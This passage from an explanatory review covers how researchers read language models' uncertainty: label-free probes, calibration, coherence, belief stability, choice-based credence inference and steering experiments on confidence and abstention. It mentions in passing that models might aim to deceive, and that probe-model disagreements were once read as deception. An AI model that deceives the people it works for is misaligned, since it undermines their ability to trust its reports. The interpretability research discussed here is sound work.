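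Zhu and colleagues train one neural network to compress the activation for a question into ten numbers, and a second to reconstruct the activation from them. In alternate stages of training, they reverse the sign of the first number and train the second network to produce the activation for the opposite event instead. The first number therefore comes to represent whatever changes sign between an event and its opposite. They interpret it as log-odds and convert it into a probability. The method uses neither the true chances nor the model's answers.

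They compared these recovered probabilities with the ones the model, Gemma-2-9b, stated when asked. They also trained an ordinary linear probe on the true chances. The table gives the results on the test questions. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite. The correlation with the true chances is r, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

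| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | r | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, each pair divided by its sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered without labels | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Linear probe trained on true chances | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The linear probe's correlation with the true chances was 1.0 on the training questions but slightly negative on new dice. The labels were exact and covered the whole range between 0 and 1, so the probe probably failed because it had too many weights. Gemma-2-9b's activations contain 3,584 numbers, more than the 3,456 training questions (including the opposites), so a linear probe can fit almost any labels without learning anything general. A penalty on large weights might have helped. The result doesn't rule out training on intermediate labels, but it shows that they don't guarantee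 a useful probe.

The probabilities recovered without labels were much more coherent than the stated ones, but no more accurate. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets, so the method seems to recover much the same information the model states in words. Dividing each stated probability by the sum for its pair also makes the stated probabilities coherent, without looking inside the model. After this adjustment, the difference in coherence between the two methods was not statistically significant.

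The researchers also partly set the scale of the recovered probabilities by dividing the log-odds by 5 before converting them, to match a setting they had used in training. Dividing by a larger number would bring every probability closer to 0.5 and could make each pair look more coherent, regardless of the model's beliefs. Researchers therefore can't use coherence between opposite events to choose the divisor.

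Dice are also a special case because their uncertainty is aleatoric. A model can learn the chances from arithmetic and from text about dice without representing any gap in its own knowledge. A method that recovers the chance of rolling a 5 might still fail to detect that the model is unsure whether the library in Millbrook opens on Sundays.

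## How can a reading of uncertainty be checked when no label gives the right answer?

Without knowing whether a statement is true, researchers can check a reading of the model's uncertainty about it by comparing that reading with other readings from the same model and with the model's choices. They can also alter the activations behind the reading and see whether the model acts differently. Results from 2026 suggest that capable models act on something like a degree of confidence, but they don't confirm the numerical scale of a truth probe's scores.

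### Calibrated to the world or to the model

A calibrated probe can still mismeasure the credence of an overconfident model. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.9 in each of its answers, but only 70% are right. A probe that scores each answer 0.7 is calibrated, but its scores are 0.2 below the model's credence.

The difference matters for predicting what the model will do. If the model is told to consult a database whenever it is less than 80% sure, the probe's scores imply that it will consult the database every time, but it never will. Observing the model's choices would reveal this error, but collecting more truth labels would not, because the labels agree with the probe.

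*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the models' own answers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models. On a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, GPT-J's answers were right 50% of the time and the probe's were right 71% of the time. The probes were also much better calibrated than the models' answers. When the two disagreed, usually one of them was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were uncommon except on this dataset, although some earlier researchers had treated disagreements between probes and models as a kind of deception.

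The probe had learned from labelled examples, whereas the model answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled answers too, it beat the probe on two of three datasets. The probe's better calibration may therefore have come from the labels rather than from anything the model believed. The probe also missed some information in GPT-J's own probabilities. On science questions, a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and GPT-J's was 90.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone.

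### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | Requirement | What researchers can test without truth labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right on claims the model should know | Only claims nobody could know, where the sensible credence is obvious |
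| Coherence | Readings obey logic and probability, and survive rephrasing | Nearly all of it |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | Whether readings stay coherent in a new subject, but not whether they are right |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | Whether altering the representation changes the output as expected |

Coherence covers more than a statement and its negation. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score, and a method that works on two statements should also work on their conjunction.

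Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use by imagining a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start recommending the newspaper. But behaviour also depends on what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform, but the two will produce different text.

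Their test question for accuracy, whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, can't reveal a probe's slope, but the claim that the number ends in a 7 could. The sensible credence in that claim is 0.1, or −2.2 in log-odds. If the model has that credence, a probe with a slope of 0.3 would score the claim 0.34, and one with a slope of 3 would score it 0.001. As with dice, though, a model might get such chances from arithmetic alone.

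Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and adding the probes' directions to the activations (steering) reliably changed behaviour. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. It is the criterion most relevant to uncertainty, because a probe can separate true from false statements, and steering along its direction can change a model's answers, even if the probe's intermediate scores are inconsistent with one another.

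### Testing whether the scores fit together

Coherence can serve as a test as well as a training signal. Suppose a probe gives Glasgow and York a score of 0.6 each as the European City of Culture for 1990. Someone who treated those scores as fair prices would pay $1.20 for two tickets, each worth $1 if its city held the title, and get back at most $1 because only one city could hold it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids such guaranteed losses exactly when some probability distribution fits them all.

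In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes measuring a model's incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per $1 of tickets. In this example, that profit is 10 cents. A standard optimisation program can calculate it from the scores and the logical relations between the events. If it is zero, no other test can show that the scores are incoherent. But as Andrews stresses, coherent beliefs can still be terrible.

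Matta and colleagues used two-part questions, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born. Telling the model that the director is David Fincher leaves it with less to work out, so its confidence should not fall. When they measured confidence by agreement among 16 sampled answers, it fell on 31% of questions.

The confidence the model stated in words violated the rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because nearly all the stated values were close to 100%. A probe with far too steep a slope could pass for the same reason, so a good result on this test means little unless the scores are spread out.

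A failure may also mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that the method is misreading them. To help separate the two, Matta and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning, and agreement between answers changed by 0.16 on average. Sampling error probably contributes too, because a share estimated from 16 answers can easily be off by 0.1. The 31% is therefore weaker evidence of incoherent beliefs than it first appears.

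### Whether a belief holds up

People's beliefs are mostly stable from day to day, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require something similar of a model. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested a related idea in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026). A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make its belief about Oslo more fragile.

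One study used a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. For each statement P classed as true, the study paired P with every other statement x not classed as false and probed the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these sentences whose score for "true" stays above a threshold. That threshold is the lowest score for "true" among the statements classed as true. If P stays above the threshold in 880 of 1,000 pairings, its stability is 0.88.

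They applied this to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using the statements about cities, medicines and word meanings that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had collected. The score for P alone typically explained 39 to 47% of the variation in stability. The scores for P, x and "Given x, P" were almost never exactly coherent, but small adjustments, typically of 0.015 to 0.062 per score, would have made them so.

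To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers matched pairs of statements that had similar scores but different stability. They asked each model whether a statement was true, challenged its answer three times, and recorded how much the probability of that answer moved each time. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability moved more on average for the less stable statements.

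The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. The consistent direction suggests a real effect, although the results are not independent because the models judged the same sets of statements. Movement also included increases in confidence, so it doesn't show that the model gave way.

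Dies and colleagues describe their scores as estimates of support for a statement, not direct observations of a hidden degree of belief. A stable belief is not necessarily a good one, because a model that never revised a mistake in response to evidence would score highly.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly why one number can't fully describe a belief. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but another toss should change the first person's estimate much more. Li and colleagues call the current prediction the "content" of a belief, and its "weight" is the number of new observations it is worth.

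One experiment measured how much weight models give to an old belief when they see new evidence. Each model received evidence about a coin and then 16 new tosses. If a change in the old share of heads affects the model's prediction four times as much as an equal change in the new share, the old belief has the weight of 4 × 16 = 64 tosses. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 64 to either a list of 64 tosses or a summary of its counts. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 tosses for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary. Larger models were no closer to 64.

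In two 8-billion-parameter models, a steering vector could produce the same prediction as a list of coin tosses, but 16 new tosses undid the vector's effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. So an experiment that moves a model's confidence to a chosen value may not give the model the belief that normally goes with that value.

### Inferring credence from choices

Economists often infer what people believe from what they choose. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applied this method to nine models, using 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

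For each case, they asked for one numerical probability, two rougher probability judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 that could explain all 16 responses, assuming that

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β are specific to each type of decision, and β is positive. If the model's responses don't reflect a common belief, no value of z will predict them well.

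For the most capable models, z predicted held-out responses, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses combined. This supports simply asking a capable model how sure it is, at least when it has no incentive to mislead.

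The decisions also tested the scale. For example, the researchers told a model to act if the probability was above 33%, offered it a bet that wins two points or loses one, or told it that missing a real case would be penalised twice as heavily as a false alarm. A model that maximises its expected score should switch from "no" to "yes" at the same credence in all three. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models shown in detail, came close to doing so, while weaker models often needed a higher credence before betting.

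The same design could test a probe by replacing the stated probability with the probe's score. If the model acts on statements scored above 0.2 when told to act above 20%, and above 0.33 when told to act above 33%, the scores have roughly the right scale. In the example of the overconfident model, this test would catch the probe that returned 0.7, even though that probe was perfectly calibrated. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5% to 33%, so a probe would also need testing at higher thresholds.

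A model's credence can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probe that reads activations before the reasoning starts could therefore measure the credence at that point correctly and still predict the final decision poorly.

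### Changing the signal and watching the model

Intervention gives more direct evidence that a model uses its confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four options and measured each model's confidence in its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions, and its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

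The causal test used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers averaged the model's activations separately over 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 correct answers with low confidence, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Because every answer was correct, the direction could not simply separate right from wrong. The model abstained on 66.5% of new questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as expected if it was now answering questions it had previously avoided.

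This result is less striking than it looks because of how the researchers defined confidence. They chose the high- and low-confidence examples by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, and adding or subtracting that tendency would change abstention whatever the model's credence. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect came through a shift in confidence, because that measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining.

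*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the confidence the model states instead of whether it abstains. Adding a high-confidence direction to the activations just after the answer raised the stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. Making the same change one token later had no effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general.

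*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) links a model's confidence in an answer to its later decision whether to give that answer. Models answered questions and rated their confidence before learning that they would choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". When models chose their confidence from ten labelled levels, it predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher across four models and two sets of questions. For confidence based on output probabilities, the difference was only about 0.02. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

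As Kumaran recognises, a real credence could produce this gap, since people act on how sure they are, whether or not they are right. A further analysis removed the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the model's choice, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer.

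A model's readiness to commit could depend on its caution as well as its credence, so passing the test of use is not enough. Varying the penalty for a mistake, as Smolin and Wilder did, would help separate the two, because a higher penalty should make a model less willing to commit without changing its credence.

### Is there a credence to find?

All these tests could fail to find a credence because the model doesn't have one. Keeling and Street interpret researchers who attribute credences to models as describing real mental states that help cause behaviour, as credences do in people. A successful probe doesn't establish that a model has such states, because it would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even if the model had a belief-like state, that state might not come in degrees, as a credence does.

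They also doubt the usual measurements. How often a model repeats an answer depends on sampling settings that the user chooses. Output probabilities are assigned to pieces of text, but a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. "Glasgow" and "It was Glasgow" have different output probabilities but express the same belief. So even if models have credences, the ones we attribute to them could be generally false.

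Levinstein and Herrmann argue in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Some sceptics say that a model can't believe anything because it only predicts text, but this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth because doing so was useful. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets their criteria for belief, in which case they think talk of beliefs would not be very useful.

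People disagree about what would count as evidence, so the question is not purely empirical. On an interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, and Smolin and Wilder's results support attributing beliefs to capable models on that basis. Keeling and Street's reading requires an internal state with the right causal role. The steering experiments come closer to showing such a state, but they haven't yet distinguished credence from caution.

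Smaller models may have no single credence for a probe to find. Li and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B lists of 64 coin tosses with different shares of heads. For every 10-point increase in that share, the probability the model assigned to heads on the next toss rose by about 7 points. But when they asked models of 8 to 12 billion parameters how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, the answers rose by only 0.2 to 3 points for the same increase. A probe that matched one of these readings would contradict the other. In a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer to the direct question rose by almost 10 points, so this problem may mainly affect the small open models that many probing studies use.
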